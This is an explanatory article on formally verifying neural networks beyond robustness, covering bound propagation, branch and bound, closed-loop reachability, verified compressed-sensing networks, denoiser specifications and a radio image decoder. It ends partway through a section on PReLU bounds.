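# Formal verification of neural networks beyond adversarial robustness: denoising, aircraft steering and learned controllers

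## What neural network verification proves

Neural network verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network behaves as specified on every input in a stated set. Testing a network on sample inputs can expose failures but can't rule them out, because even a set such as "every picture that differs slightly from this one" has far too many members to test. The earliest attempt at verification known to Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) dates from 2001 and covered networks with a single hidden layer. Their paper, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, dates the first work on non-trivial networks to about 2017. Since then, researchers have mostly verified image classifiers, usually checking whether a small change to a picture can change its label. The same methods work on networks that advise pilots, steer vehicles or clean up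 noisy signals, but somebody first has to define correct behaviour for those networks.

### Networks and specifications

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In most verification work that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative.

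If every ReLU in a network is held in a fixed state, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When the input changes enough to flip a ReLU, a different linear formula applies. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with each piece valid on its own flat-sided region of the input space. Networks with smooth nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid, have no such pieces, and verifiers have to approximate those functions.

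A specification, also called a property, says which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, give the standard form, in which f is the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of outputs:

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that every input x in a set X produces an output in a set Y. Linear constraints can define both sets. The verifier usually searches for a counterexample, which is an x in X whose output falls outside Y. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that the answer "unsatisfiable" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property holds.

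### Why most specifications are about robustness

Local robustness is the property that a network's answer changes little or not at all within a small region around one chosen input. For a classifier, X is the set of inputs within some distance ε of a picture, and Y is the set of outputs in which the picture's own class still has the highest score. Local robustness became the usual property because it is easy to specify. Specifying that a camera network recognises pedestrians would require X to be the set of all images that show a pedestrian, which nobody can define mathematically. Local robustness needs only a labelled example and a radius, not an account of what a pedestrian is or what the network is for, so a dataset of ten thousand labelled pictures yields ten thousand specifications. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues,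 2025) classes it as a geometric property for this reason. The small regions around known examples stand in for the set of inputs that the network will meet in use, which has no precise definition.

The task does not fix the radius, and the result can depend entirely on it. Kouvaros and colleagues checked a Boeing image classifier on 20 pictures that it had labelled correctly, allowing two hours for each. At a radius of 0.0001, their verifier proved all 20 robust. At 0.001, it proved 6, found counterexamples for 2 and ran out of time on 12. At 0.01, it proved none, found counterexamples for 10 and ran out of time on the other 10. A proof of robustness around a picture shows only that the network's label stays the same within the radius, even if that label is wrong.

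### A small network, worked through

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

The property to verify is that f never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that f is the distance between x1 and x2, so its maximum is 1, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). A verifier has to prove the property by applying general rules.

The rule that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation. Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values from limits on the input, and the interval version keeps one pair of numbers for each value. Here x1 − x2 is smallest when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, and largest the other way round, so it lies between −1 and 1, as does x2 − x1. After the ReLU each lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, these bounds don't prove the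 property. No input gives 2, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would both have to equal 1. The interval bounds include 2 because they don't record how the two differences are related.

A linear relaxation keeps some of it. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, so that its state is undecided. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, a paper on wireless image transmission, bound the ReLU between two straight lines:

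αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper limit is (z + 1)/2. Adding the limits for the two ReLUs gives (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel and leave 1, which proves the property and is also the true maximum. They cancel because the limits stay written as formulas in x1 and x2 until the last step. The lower line is valid for every α in the range, so a verifier can tune the slopes for the tightest result without invalidating the proof. α-CROWN, a widely used bound propagation method, does this tuning by gradient descent.

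Case splitting reaches the same answer even with plain intervals. If x1 ≥ x2, ReLU(x2 − x1) is zero and the other ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so f is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. The case x1 < x2 is symmetric. The two cases cover the whole square, so f stays below 1.5 everywhere on it.

The relaxation happened to be enough here, but it cannot prove that f is always at most x1 + x2, which is also true. It gives only the bound f ≤ 1, and x1 + x2 is close to 0 near the corner (0, 0), so it cannot rule out a violation there. The split proves the property because f − x1 − x2 equals −2x2 in one case and −2x1 in the other, and neither can be positive.

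Branch and bound combines the two ideas by splitting a verification problem into smaller cases until the bounds settle each one. Bunel and colleagues first rewrite the property as a single number that must stay positive, such as 1.5 − f. The verifier then computes a guaranteed lower limit for this number over all of X. If the limit is positive, the property holds throughout X. If the verifier finds an input that makes the number negative, that input is a counterexample and the verifier can stop. If neither happens, it splits the problem and repeats the work on each part, where the bounds are usually tighter. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers use branch and bound.

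A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a ReLU. Halving the range of x1 works in the example because, on each half, interval bounds limit one ReLU to 0.5 and the other to 1, and the total of 1.5 is just enough. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting the input range works well on small problems with few inputs. For image networks, which have thousands of inputs, they recommend splitting on ReLUs and choosing each one by a quick estimate of how much the split would improve the bound.

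The example also shows the difference between soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Interval bounds are sound because the true values always lie inside them. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval bounds are not complete, since they return "unknown" for the property involving 1.5 even though it is true. Branch and bound over ReLUs is complete because there are finitely many cases, and fixing every ReLU leaves a linear problem that standard methods solve exactly.

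Not every tool is sound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe one example, SobolBox, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report of the field's annual contest. SobolBox samples a network at many points, searches for the extremes of its output, and reports that the property holds if those extremes stay within the limits. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The search may have missed the worst input, a possibility that verification is meant to rule out.

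### The cost of an exact answer

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies a list of clauses, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause becomes

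1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three options is true and 0 if none is. Add the clauses up, and an input that makes the total equal the number of clauses solves the puzzle. A verifier that always found such inputs quickly would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly too.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the published proof. A counterexample is quick to check only if its numbers are not enormously long, and Katz and colleagues had given no limit on their length. The way the proof represented true and false by real numbers near 1 and 0 was also flawed. Sälzer and Lange fixed the missing limit by guessing the state of each ReLU instead of the input. Once the states are fixed, linear programming finds a suitable input in reasonable time or shows that there is none. The original claim therefore stands, and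 simplifying the network does little to help, since the problem is still NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. Only a cap on the number of ReLUs makes it tractable in general.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In an early test, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The search could ignore many of the ReLUs, and a ReLU that stays in one state over all of X needs no split. The difficulty therefore depends on the size of both X and the network, and a larger radius can make an easy robustness check infeasible.

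The worst case still occurs in practice. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 robustness checks on six image classifiers trained with methods chosen to make them provably robust. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, had 1,000 seconds per check and could not determine whether the property held in 2,994 of them, about 5 per cent overall and 14 per cent on the worst network. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running that single input through the network, but the evidence that none exists may be the entire tree of cases, whose size can grow exponentially.

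### Networks inside a loop

The properties discussed so far are open-loop properties, which constrain the network's output on a single call but not the effects of that output. One example is "if the gap to the car ahead is under ten metres, command braking". A closed-loop property, such as "the car never touches the one ahead", concerns how the network and the plant behave together over time, where the plant is the physical or simulated system that the network controls. A controller can satisfy the braking rule and still crash, because a car at high speed needs more than ten metres to slow down.

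Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a system as

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + e)·δ.

Here x is the current state (such as position and speed), F describes how the plant moves by itself, u(x) is the network's command, B describes how the command acts on the plant, e is a disturbance from a stated set, and δ is the step length. The system counts as safe if every trajectory reaches a goal set at some step and none enters an unsafe set at any step.

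To prove the second half, a verifier computes reachable sets, which contain all the states the system can be in at a given time, starting from a given set of states. Exact sets are usually too complicated to store, so the verifier computes a simpler, larger set that contains the exact one. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) runs the computation as a loop. It takes each piece of the current set with the command that applies there, encloses every state the plant can reach before the next command, and caps the number of pieces to keep the work manageable. Such proofs normally cover a fixed number of steps. Kouvaros and colleagues note that questions about unlimited time are often undecidable,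 meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them.

The excess in these larger sets grows from step to step, as a one-variable system shows. Let the controller be u(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, and let the next state be x + u(x)/2, so the state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval bounds put u(x) between −1 and 1. Adding half of that range to the range of x gives −1.5 to 1.5, and the next step starts from there. After ten steps the computed set runs from about −58 to 58, while the true one runs from about −0.001 to 0.001. The bounds on the network are exact for the range they are given at every step, so all of the error comes from treating x and u(x) as unrelated, which allows impossible cases such as x = 1 with u(x) = 1.

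Linear bounds fix this case because they keep u(x) as a formula in x, and with α set to 1 they recover the halving exactly. Another error arises with several state variables. The true reachable set may be a thin diagonal strip, and a box around it includes corners the system never reaches. The next step moves those corners too and draws a new box around the result. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) listed this accumulation of error first among its open questions.

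Akinwande and colleagues address this problem by treating all the steps as one long computation, with a copy of the controller for each step. They bound the whole computation together instead of starting afresh at each step, which preserves the connections between early and late states. Branch and bound can then split either a ReLU in one of the copies or the range of a state variable. The drawback is that twenty steps require twenty copies of every ReLU, and in September 2026 they still described scalability as the central obstacle in the field.

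### Attaching the property to the network

Many verifiers accept only simple properties, typically a range for each input and a linear condition on the outputs. The property f ≤ x1 + x2 does not fit this form because the limit on the output f depends on the inputs. The standard solution is to add layers that compute the property itself. A skip connection carries x1 and x2 past the network to a final layer that computes x1 + x2 − f, and the verifier checks whether the result can ever be negative. This makes the network slightly larger but requires no new verification theory.

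Logical combinations work in the same way. Bunel and colleagues encode "at least one of these conditions holds" as the maximum of several numbers and "all of them hold" as the minimum. ReLUs can compute both, since max(a, b) equals a + ReLU(b − a). The competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe encode more complex properties. In one, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and additional layers, some using sines and cosines, compute how badly those settings violate the grid's physical limits. The verifier must show that the worst violation stays within a tolerance.

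Extra layers can also go in front of the network, as in another benchmark that places a generative model before a digit classifier. The model turns a few numbers into a slanted version of a given image, so X becomes a small region of values for those numbers instead of a set of pixel values. To compare two networks, one can join them at a shared input and bound the difference between their outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this with a network and a part cut out of it, to prove that the part alone behaves nearly like the whole.

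In all these cases, the proof covers the combined network. If the grid equations contain a mistake, or the generative model produces slanted digits that look nothing like real ones, the verifier will not detect the error, and the theorem it proves will be true of the combined network but not necessarily of the real system or images it was meant to represent.

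## Recovering sparse signals from few measurements

Local robustness is only a partial specification, since a network can satisfy it and still be wrong. A complete specification rules out wrong answers on every input in X, but most tasks given to neural networks lack one. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) chose a task with an exact definition and proved that their networks solve it for every signal in a stated set.

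Compressed sensing means recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. The signal is a vector x of n numbers, and each of the m measurements is a weighted sum of those numbers. The measurements form the vector y = Ax, where the matrix A holds the weights. Because m is smaller than n, infinitely many vectors fit the same y. Recovery becomes possible when x is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. According to *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005), 2l + 1 random measurements are enough to single out a vector with l non-zero entries, however long the vector is. Finding that vector is much harder, and in general requires searching through sets of l columns of A for one with a weighted sum equal to y.

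The measurements here are exact. This is signal recovery and not noise removal.

### Stating correctness completely

Let X be the set of all vectors with exactly l non-zero entries, each between a minimum size ε and 1. The network receives y and returns n numbers, z1 to zn, one for each entry of the signal. A positive number means that the entry is non-zero. For every x in X and every position i, the specification requires:

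if xi ≥ ε, then zi > 0;

if xi = 0, then zi < 0.

A network that meets both conditions at all n positions finds the right positions for every signal in X. The values can then be found by solving linear equations, provided the l columns of A at those positions are linearly independent. The verifier treats multiplication by A as an extra first layer so it can work with the set X of signals, which is more convenient than the set of measurements.

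A small example shows what such a network computes. Take three entries and two measurements,

y1 = x1 + 0.4·x3 and y2 = x2 + 0.4·x3,

and suppose that exactly one entry is non-zero and lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is the first entry, y2 is zero. If it is the second, y1 is zero. If it is the third, y1 and y2 are equal. These outputs therefore have the right signs in every case:

z1 = y1 − y2 − 0.25

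z2 = y2 − y1 − 0.25

z3 = y1 − ReLU(y1 − y2) − 0.1

The third output needs its ReLU because no linear formula in y1 and y2 has the right sign for all these signals. If a third measurement gave x3 directly, subtracting a constant from each entry would be enough.

A proof of the two conditions also shows that any two signals in X with different non-zero positions have different measurements under A. If their measurements were the same, the network would return the same output for both and be wrong about at least one.

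In compressed sensing, the definition of a correct answer is short and an answer is easy to check, but finding the sparsest vector that fits the measurements is NP-hard. A fast neural network is therefore useful even though the problem is fully defined, and a proof can remove the usual doubt about the network's answers. Animal classification is different. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues, plausibly, that anyone who could define a correct animal classifier mathematically would probably no longer need a neural network.

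### Training for the worst signal

The networks are small. The first layer makes several scaled copies of each measurement, and a stack of fully connected ReLU layers follows. Skip connections carry the first layer's values to every later layer, and Bunel and colleagues found these connections critical in all but the easiest settings.

Ordinary training lowers the average error, but a single signal with too large an error makes the specification false. The training method therefore looks for signals with large errors at every step. It draws one at random from the corners of X, where every non-zero entry equals either ε or 1, because the hardest signals tended to be there. It finds another with AutoPGD, a search that repeatedly changes a signal in the direction that increases the network's error. After each change, the search returns the signal to X by clipping its values to the range from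 ε to 1 and setting all but the l largest to zero. The network then trains on whichever signal gives the larger error. An extra penalty, IBP-R, favours networks that are easier to verify. If the user can choose the measurements, the same procedure can adjust A along with the network.

### Bounds and branches for sparse signals

Bound propagation produces a linear function c1·x1 + … + cn·xn, plus a constant, that never exceeds the output zi. To prove that zi is positive, the verifier must find the minimum of this function over X. It could minimise each term separately if the entries of x could vary independently, but exactly l entries must be non-zero. Treating each pattern of non-zero positions as a separate case would remove this dependence, but with 5 non-zero entries out of 50, there would be 2,118,760 cases to check.

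Bunel and colleagues find the exact minimum without listing patterns. For each entry, they compute the least it could contribute if it were non-zero, which is ε·ci when ci is positive and ci when ci is negative. Then they add the l smallest contributions. With ε = 0.5, l = 3 and c = (2, 1, −3, 4, −1), the contributions are 1, 0.5, −3, 2 and −1, and the three smallest sum to −3.5. Letting every entry range freely from 0 to 1 would give a looser bound of −4, because it would allow signals with only two non-zero entries. The number of operations grows in proportion to n, or O(n).

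Research on attacks that alter a few pixels of an image has used this trick before. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses the same sum of lowest contributions and traces earlier versions to two papers from 2020. It also proves that the minimum stays the same over the smallest convex set containing all the altered images, so no bound of this linear kind can be tighter than the sum.

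The minimum is exact for the linear function, but that function may lie well below the network's true output, in which case the verifier has to split X. To decide how, Bunel and colleagues took one position in a network with n = 50 and m = 30, fixed random selections of the other entries as zero or non-zero, and computed bounds for 5,000 of the resulting subsets. Subsets with fewer patterns tended to have tighter bounds, so the researchers split on the signal's entries rather than on ReLUs. This also reduces the computation needed for each bound.

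Bunel and colleagues split the problem by which entry is the next non-zero one, going from left to right. The more obvious split is by whether a given entry is non-zero. For signals with n = 50 entries, l = 5 of them non-zero, that puts 211,876 patterns in the non-zero branch and 1,906,884 in the zero branch, so the zero branch is nearly as hard as the original problem. (The paper gives these counts with the wrong powers of ten, which makes the imbalance look like 900 to 1 when it is 9 to 1.) With the left-to-right split, if the first non-zero entry is entry 1, there are 211,876 ways to place the other four. If it is entry 2, entry 1 must be zero and 194,580 ways remain, and so on down to a single way if it is entry 46. Every branch fixes one more non-zero position, and no pattern appears in two branches. After l choices the pattern is settled. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier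 halves the widest remaining range of values. The verifier also runs the network on a sample signal from each branch, in case that signal is a counterexample.

### What the verifier proved

Bunel and colleagues trained networks for signals with 30, 40 and 50 entries, 5 of them non-zero, with ε = 0.5 and varying numbers of measurements. The verifier proved both conditions at every position for every network. Proving that an output is positive when its entry is non-zero took less time than proving that it is negative when the entry is zero, because the first proof starts with fewer patterns. For n = 50, it starts with 211,876 patterns, and the second starts with nine times as many.

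Networks with fewer measurements took longer to verify. The paper suggests that these networks have to compute a more strongly nonlinear function, which linear bounds follow less closely. The three-entry example fits that explanation, though the paper does not test it separately. Training A together with the network shortened verification, most of all when there were few measurements. Networks trained for a fixed random A still passed verification in full, which matters when a physical sensor determines A.

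One of the networks for n = 50 finds the non-zero positions in 0.27 milliseconds on a graphics processor, or 2.1 milliseconds on a CPU. Verification takes seconds to hours but is done only once per network. Any change to n, m, l or A requires a new network and a new proof. Traditional solvers reportedly take "seconds" per signal, but none was timed on the same problems, so the size of the speed advantage is uncertain.

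They also trained a network to recover a signal with 15 entries from five exact measurements and four binary ones. A binary measurement records only whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Several vectors may therefore fit the same measurements, so the specification only requires the network to find the positions of the non-zero entries. The only change to training was computing the new measurements. The proof required a bounding method that uses more computation, as well as splits inside the network, including on the sign functions that produce the binary values. It succeeded, but took a long time for such a short signal. They checked that the exact measurements alone would not have been enough.

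### The comparison with basis pursuit

Basis pursuit is the standard fast method for compressed sensing. Among all vectors that fit the measurements, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, whereas minimising the number of non-zero entries is hard. The two problems often have the same solution.

Basis pursuit and the small network differ in the three-entry example. If x = (0, 0, 1), both measurements are 0.4. The vector (0.4, 0.4, 0) gives the same measurements, and its entries sum to 0.8 instead of 1. Basis pursuit therefore picks it and gets all three positions wrong, while the small network gets them right.

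Bunel and colleagues proved a network correct for a fixed A, with n = 30, m = 15, l = 5 and ε = 0.5. Using an exact optimiser, they then found a signal in X on which basis pursuit fails. The paper describes the failure as a gap of more than 0.2 between the measurements of the true signal and those of the answer. This must be a slip, since basis pursuit always returns a vector with the same measurements as the true signal. They presumably meant a gap between the vectors themselves.

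The comparison is uneven, as the paper notes. The network trains only on signals whose non-zero entries are at least ε, while basis pursuit doesn't use this minimum, because adding it would make the problem non-convex and no longer a linear program. In the three-entry example, the minimum of 0.5 would by itself rule out the wrong answer, which has entries of 0.4. The paper's version of basis pursuit also omits the constraint that no entry is negative, which a linear program can easily include. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) shows that this constraint alone can make a sparse vector the only solution.

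Classical theory also predicts rare failures. Donoho and Tanner's 2005 paper covers random matrices with half as many measurements as signal entries, the same ratio as here. For large problems, basis pursuit recovers typical signals as long as the number of non-zero entries is at most 38 per cent of the number of measurements. It is guaranteed to recover every signal only up to about 9 per cent, or 13 per cent if all entries are non-negative. Five non-zero entries and 15 measurements give 33 per cent, so basis pursuit should succeed on most signals and fail on some. These limits apply to very large problems and are only a rough guide at n = 30.

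The counterexample therefore shows that the network has a guarantee that basic basis pursuit lacks. A conventional program could still solve the same problem by trying all 142,506 patterns for n = 30 and solving the linear equations for each, which would be slower but correct by design.

### Whether these were the first fully correct networks

Bunel and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their networks are the first that an automated verifier has proved correct for a precise computational task. Five years earlier, Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, had announced the first proof that a network's output is correct, within a tolerance, for every input of interest. Their network estimates a camera's sideways offset and angle from a picture of an idealised road. They divided the possible camera positions into 960,000 small cells, bounded the network's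 output over all the pictures from each cell, and compared those bounds with the true positions. They proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units on a range of 80 and that the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. The proof covers every camera position in the stated range, but it is a weak form of correctness because it allows an offset error of up to 16 per cent of the offset range.

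Other tasks come close too. In a learned database index, a small network predicts where a key sits in a sorted list. Following work from 2021, *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) limits the permitted error for such keys, whose true positions are all known. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) bounds how badly a network that approximates the solution to a differential equation violates the equation and its starting and boundary conditions. In general, this does not bound the network's distance from the true solution.

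All three allow a tolerance, so the claim to be first holds if "correct" means exactly right. Exact correctness is possible largely because the network only has to output whether each entry is zero. Its numbers can be imprecise and still give the right yes-or-no answer, as long as their signs are right. A network that had to output the entries' values would almost always be slightly off.

### Noise, unknown sparsity and longer signals

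The theorem assumes that y equals Ax exactly. Some noise would be harmless, because a continuous function that is positive everywhere on a closed and bounded set such as X has a positive minimum there. The proof does not calculate that minimum, so users don't know how much noise is safe. Le and colleagues verify decoders under a stated range of noise, but they guarantee a minimum reconstruction quality instead of an exact answer.

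The user must also know l in advance. When l is 5, X excludes signals with four or six non-zero entries. It also excludes signals with a negative entry and, when ε is 0.5, signals with an entry of 0.3. The proof does not cover the network's output on any of these signals, and the user may not be able to tell from the output that the signal was outside X.

Signal length is the other obstacle. With l = 5, going from 50 entries to 100 multiplies the number of patterns by about 36, to 75 million. A 28-by-28-pixel image has about 2.4 trillion patterns of five pixels. Good bounds can settle many patterns at once, but some proofs for n = 50 already took hours.

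Later research appears to have adopted the branching method but not the task. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, verify that changing a few pixels cannot change an image classifier's label, and one of their two ways of splitting the problem also fixes one more position at a time. Bunel and colleagues set every skipped entry to zero, which keeps the branches separate, whereas Deng and colleagues leave skipped pixels free to change, so their branches overlap and a proof for one can also cover cases in another. With five changed pixels, they proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. The property they verify is again local robustness, which only partly specifies what the classifier should do.

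## Removing noise from received images

Unlike the compressed-sensing networks, a denoiser has neither exact measurements nor yes-or-no answers. It receives y = x + e, where x is a clean signal or image and e is unknown noise, and returns an estimate D(y) of x. The specification must therefore define how much error is acceptable. Some plausible definitions accept denoisers that remove no noise, or reject good ones.

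### Three candidate properties

Write ‖v‖ for the size of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and suppose that the noise never exceeds size ε. One candidate is closeness to a chosen clean image x:

‖D(x + e) − x‖ ≤ δ for every allowed e.

Another is non-expansion, which means that outputs are never further apart than inputs:

‖D(y) − D(y′)‖ ≤ ‖y − y′‖ for all y and y′.

The last is no added error, which means that the output is never further from the clean image than the input was:

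‖D(x + e) − x‖ ≤ ‖e‖ for every clean x and every allowed e.

The identity map, D(y) = y, satisfies non-expansion and no added error but removes no noise. A map that returns the same grey picture for every input also satisfies non-expansion, because its outputs are all identical. Closeness excludes the identity map when δ is smaller than ε. It excludes constant maps only if it is required for at least two clean images more than 2δ apart, because a map that always returns x satisfies closeness for x.

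No added error also rejects useful denoisers. One example is soft thresholding, a classical method that Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, build into a neural network. It moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. With a threshold of 0.2, the formula is

S(z) = sign(z) · max(|z| − 0.2, 0).

Suppose noise changes each value by at most 0.2. A clean 0 then arrives between −0.2 and 0.2, and S restores it to 0. A clean 1 can arrive as 0.8, which S turns into 0.6, doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4. Even a 1 that arrives without noise comes out as 0.8. S is still a good denoiser for a signal that is mostly zeros. If nine zeros and a single 1 are each off by 0.2, S reduces the mean error from 0.2 to at most 0.04.

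S satisfies non-expansion, because its graph has slope 0 or 1 everywhere. It satisfies closeness with δ = 0 around a clean 0 and with δ = 0.4 around a clean 1. A verifier could prove both properties, since S(z) equals ReLU(z − 0.2) − ReLU(−z − 0.2).

### The uses and costs of non-expansion

Non-expansion matters most when an algorithm applies the same denoiser many times. In plug-and-play restoration, which can sharpen or enlarge a picture, each round adjusts the current estimate to fit the measured data better and then passes it through a denoiser. A denoiser that increases the differences between images can make the estimates drift further each round instead of settling. *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction* (Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that two methods that penalise expansion during training diverged when enlarging a test picture threefold.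 The penalty applies only to the training images.

A guarantee for all inputs involves the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which the distance between two outputs never exceeds K times the distance between their inputs. A network is non-expansive if K is at most 1. *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers* (2026) points out that computing K exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. Designers therefore bound the constant of each layer and multiply the bounds, which gives an upper bound for the whole network without a verifier.

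Strict limits can make a network return its input almost unchanged. Shukla and Nair rescaled every layer of DnCNN, a standard denoising network, to a constant of at most 1. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by about 3 decibels (dB) when the mean squared error doubles. On grey-level photographs with noise of standard deviation 15, 25 and 50 (out of 255), the rescaled network scored 24.9, 20.5 and 14.9 dB. The noisy photographs score about 24.6, 20.2 and 14.2 dB, so the network removed little noise. Ordinary DnCNN scored 31.6, 28.9 and 25.1 dB. Shukla and Nair's own design, which alternates soft thresholding with rescaled convolutions, recovered most of the difference, with 30.5, 27.8 and 24.4 dB.

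Sinha and colleagues limit expansion by averaging shifted copies of the image. A network computes the weights from a reference image, and a correction step makes the averaging non-expansive. The proof applies only while the reference stays fixed, so their algorithm updates it for about 20 rounds and then freezes it. Shukla and Nair's proof also requires a fixed image, the noisy one that each layer mixes back in. Neither proof directly covers a change to the input that also changes the fixed image.

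A good denoiser may need to move some inputs farther apart. Suppose clean values are always 0 or 1 and the noise is at most 0.4. Rounding to the nearest whole number restores every value exactly, but it sends 0.4 to 0 and 0.6 to 1, which widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 1. A non-expansive denoiser's outputs for those two inputs can differ by at most 0.2, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.4 or more. *Physics Matters in PnP* (Wolf, Fadili and colleagues, 2026) studies the denoiser with the lowest possible mean squared error. The paper gives an upper bound on this denoiser's Lipschitz constant that grows as the noise shrinks, and recovery guarantees that do not require the denoiser to be non-expansive.

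### Closeness for sensor signals

Closeness is the only one of these properties that limits the error to a stated amount, but someone has to choose that amount, δ. In an early example, *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*, Pal and Johnson (2022) studied an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder cleaned up sensor signals before they reached a controller. Pal and Johnson based δ on the limited range of values the controller could accept.

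Each signal had 100 time samples, and the noise was a single short spike. Pal and Johnson computed a set containing every output the network could produce for spikes within given limits, then compared that set with the clean signal at each sample. The largest possible deviation in their example was about 0.036. All 100 samples passed with a tolerance of 0.0389, but only 95 passed with a tolerance of 0.0233. They said the right way to measure the success of such networks was an open question.

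### A decoder for radio symbols

In October 2026, Le and colleagues applied a closeness property to pictures sent by radio. An encoder network turns a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels into k complex numbers, called symbols, each of which sets the strength and phase of a radio wave. A decoder network rebuilds the photograph from the received symbols. Training the two networks together replaces the usual separate steps of compression and error correction. Le and colleagues built small, medium and large models, with k equal to 32, 192 and 256 respectively.

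If s is the list of transmitted symbols, the receiver gets

h·s + n,

where n is random noise and h is a rotation left over after the receiver has corrected for the channel. The input set X contains all the symbols that can arrive when each real coordinate of n stays within three standard deviations and h rotates by at most δ degrees. (In this setting δ is an angle, and τ is the error tolerance.) The output condition limits the mean absolute error over all pixel values:

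(|x1 − x̂1| + … + |xn − x̂n|)/n ≤ τ,

where x is the original photograph, x̂ is the decoder's output, and the n under the fraction is the number of pixel values. Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, as in the small network worked through earlier. Local robustness would compare the output with the decoder's own noise-free output. Comparing it with the original also counts whatever the encoder lost in compression.

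Three standard deviations cover about 99.7 per cent of the noise on each coordinate, but the large model has 512 coordinates. If they vary independently, all of them stay within that range in only about a quarter of transmissions. A box that covered 99.7 per cent of transmissions would need to extend to about 4.6 standard deviations. The proof does not cover transmissions outside the three-deviation box, though the decoder may well perform acceptably on them, because noise rarely pushes every coordinate in its worst direction at once.

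### Making the decoder verifiable

Existing bound propagation tools could not handle this decoder, for three reasons.

The decoder uses parametric ReLUs, or PReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a learned slope a instead of setting them to zero. Replacing them with ordinary ReLUs would have lowered picture quality by 1.8 to 2.2 dB. The limits for an ordinary ReLU are not valid for a PReLU, because one of them requires the output to be at least zero, and a PReLU with a = 0.25 turns −1 into −0.25. For an input z between a negative l and a positive u, Le and colleagues use a lower line through the origin with any slope from a to 1, and an upper line joining the two ends of the graph, (l, al) and (u, u). They prove that these limits are sound whenever a is at most 1. Setting a to 0 gives the usual ReLU limits, so α-CROWN can tune the lower slope as before.

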